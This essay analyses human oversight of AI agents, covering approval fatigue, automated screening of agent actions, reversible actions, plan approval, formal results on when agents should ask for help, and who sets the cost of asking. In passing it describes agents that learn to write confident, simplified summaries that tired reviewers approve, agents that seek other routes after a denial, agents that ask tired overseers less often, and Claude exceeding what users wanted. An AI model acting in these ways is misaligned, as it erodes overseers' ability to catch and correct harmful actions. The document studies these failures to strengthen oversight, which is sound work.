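Asking about everything requires ten times as many requests and stops fewer harmful actions. The 10% is an assumption, and the result would reverse if the overseer's detection rate stayed above about 14.4%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and also finds that it is safer to ask about some actions than about all of them. It applies an assumed pattern of fatigue to real actions with risk scores, so it shows that more requests can make oversight less safe, but a trial with people would be needed to measure the point at which this happens.

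### How experienced users supervise

People who use agents a lot move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users stopped the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners.

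Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. It argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company again has an interest in this conclusion, but the data fit it. They also fit a less reassuring explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction. In about a third of all interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the common reasons were obviously related to danger.

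Watching also works only if there is time to react. A person can stop an agent that is halfway through rewriting a program, but can't recall a payment after the agent has sent it. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside companies had built on Claude, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified each action separately, so it may have missed cases where a series of reversible steps together do permanent damage.

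### How agents can weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies design agents makes oversight worse over time. Users have to check the agent while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it presents its own recommendation first, which makes agreeing easier than judging independently. As people do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills needed to spot errors. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

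Mitchell and colleagues add that training can reinforce the problem. If a company counts approvals as a sign of success, an agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept quickly. People would then approve more requests while checking them less carefully. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't present a case of it happening. Much of the evidence for declining skill also comes from other kinds of automation or from short studies of people using chatbots.

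The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues' argument may be that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already in progress. Authorising a step is harder, but people may still adapt, and Anthropic's data suggest that some already do, by giving up step-by-step approval.

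### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the calculation.

| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | The overseer may catch more of what remains | Some harmful actions go ahead without review |
| Approval of plans | One longer request replaces many short ones | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes do less harm | Someone still has to notice them |
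| Automated screening | More of the requests that reach a person are about harmful actions | The software misses some harmful actions |
| Support for the overseer's judgement | The overseer catches more | Reviews take longer |

Companies are moving toward fewer approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions to reach a reviewer, and that Perplexity and Anthropic have told the US government that approval fatigue is a central weakness.

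Approving a whole plan can take much less attention than approving each action. If a trip takes 40 actions, approving each one for 10 seconds takes almost seven minutes, while approving a plan with a budget, dates and cancellation terms might take two. But an agent may not follow its plan, even though Mitchell and colleagues report that developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable picture of what the agent will do. Separate software therefore has to compare each action with the approved plan and ask the person again when the agent departs from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents look for another way after someone denies a request, so a refusal should also cover other routes to the same result.

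Making an action reversible can remove the need to ask. An agent can save a draft, keep a copy of a deleted file or choose a refundable fare. If a mistake would then take ten minutes to undo, its harm is far below the break-even level in the first example. For actions that do need approval, the agent can say in the prompt whether the person can undo them and for how long.

Automated screening raises the share of requests sent to an overseer that deserve a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's software blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose those rates apply to 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The software flags about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. If it sends all 57 to a person, about three in ten are harmful instead of one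 in 500, and the break-even harm for an overseer who catches 17% of harmful actions falls from 8 hours to about three and a half minutes. Three or four harmful actions go ahead unflagged. The software's 17% miss rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from so few cases.

When auto mode flags an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed before asking a person. The software hands control back to the person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This saves the person's attention, but it loses some of the benefit of asking them about a small set of suspicious actions.

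A company can support the overseer's judgement by asking them to write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related changes for review, or enforcing breaks. These steps take time, but doubling the reading time from 10 to 20 seconds is worthwhile if it more than doubles the chance of catching a harmful action. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, which lets the company measure that chance directly. Out of twenty planted errors, an overseer with a 5% catch rate would find about one, and an overseer with a 17% rate would find three or four, so the company would have to pool results from several people to tell these rates apart. It would also be monitoring its employees, and could misuse the results to rate their performance.

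Most of these supports have not been tested for agents. Medicine has tried similar ones, such as ranking warnings by severity and requiring a reason for an override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that single-site studies have shown only that each is feasible.

### Keeping approval for rare, irreversible actions

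Together, the remedies leave a small set of requests worth a person's full attention. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions, of which 8 are irreversible and one of those 8 is harmful.

| Agent asks about | Total reading time | Chance of stopping the irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, 10 seconds each | 2.8 hours | 5 to 17% |
| Irreversible actions only, 2 minutes each | 16 minutes | 80%, if careful reading works that well |

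The 80% is a guess, but even if two minutes of reading catches only 17%, the second policy protects at least as well in a tenth of the time.

Anthropic's study contains evidence against keeping the human at all. Its screening software caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers would have caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. But the testers were reading a stream of mostly routine prompts, and rare approvals would replace that arrangement. Nobody has yet measured how well people do when an agent asks only a few times a week.

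A user overseeing the system is also well placed to catch mistakes about what they authorised, because they know what they meant. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to tidy up a set of code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review there.

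*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows mathematically when an agent can safely ask for help less often over time. In its model, an agent meets a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound quickly. With a 0.1% risk at each of 10,000 steps, the agent has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

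The first half of the result is that, in general, an agent must keep asking its mentor for advice at a steady rate. Otherwise, in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, where advice about one region doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks too rarely gets no advice about most regions and has to guess there.

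In the more hopeful second half, the agent can ask less and less often while its safety approaches the mentor's, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for a standard learning algorithm to learn. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, with occasional random checks, and asks whenever a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this half to settings where an action can permanently change the situations that follow.

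The decline in questions can be very slow. The guaranteed limit on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, this limit allows questions in 10% of a million steps with one feature and in 72% with ten. A real agent might need far fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

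Both halves assume a mentor who follows a fixed policy and answers every time, and the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. An overseer whose detection rate falls from 17% to 5% during a session doesn't meet these assumptions. The mentor also demonstrates an action without first seeing the agent's proposal, which is closer to having overseers write down their own view first than to having them click yes or no.

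### Who sets the cost of asking

An agent that decides whether to consult its overseer has to weigh the benefit against a penalty for asking, and whoever sets that penalty largely determines how much oversight takes place. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this choice. The agent can act or ask, and the human can trust it or oversee it. If the agent acts without asking, the human can't override it. A later version, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), subtracts one penalty whenever the agent asks and a second when the human then steps in.

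Suppose an action has a 1 in 500 chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and the overseer would catch it 17% of the time. Asking for approval then saves $34 on average, so the agent asks if its designer sets the cost of an interruption at 50 cents, but not at $40. The agent also needs a good estimate of the risk. If it puts the chance of harm at 1 in 500,000, it calculates that asking saves only about 3 cents, and it goes ahead without asking even when the cost is set at 50 cents.

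The agent could also use the overseer's fatigue as a reason not to ask. If the overseer's detection rate falls to 5%, the $34 becomes $10, and an agent that follows the formula will ask a tired overseer less often. For a serious irreversible action, the agent should instead wait until the overseer has rested or send the request to someone else.

So the agent can supply estimates, but it shouldn't set the cost or exempt itself from asking. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a suitable division of work, in which written rules require review of certain actions and software outside the agent enforces those rules. The agent can request further reviews when it is uncertain, but it can't remove the required ones. The program that coordinates several agents can also request further reviews.

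The user can reasonably set the cost when only their own time and files are at stake. When customers or colleagues could suffer, the user has an incentive to rush, so the employer should set a minimum that the user can't lower. The company that sells the agent benefits when the agent runs longer without stopping, which is a reason not to let that company decide alone.

Users currently have little say in how often an agent asks for their approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which evaluates five commercial agents, finds that the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control, if at all. Many people also keep the default setting, so in practice the vendor decides how often they have a chance to refuse an action.
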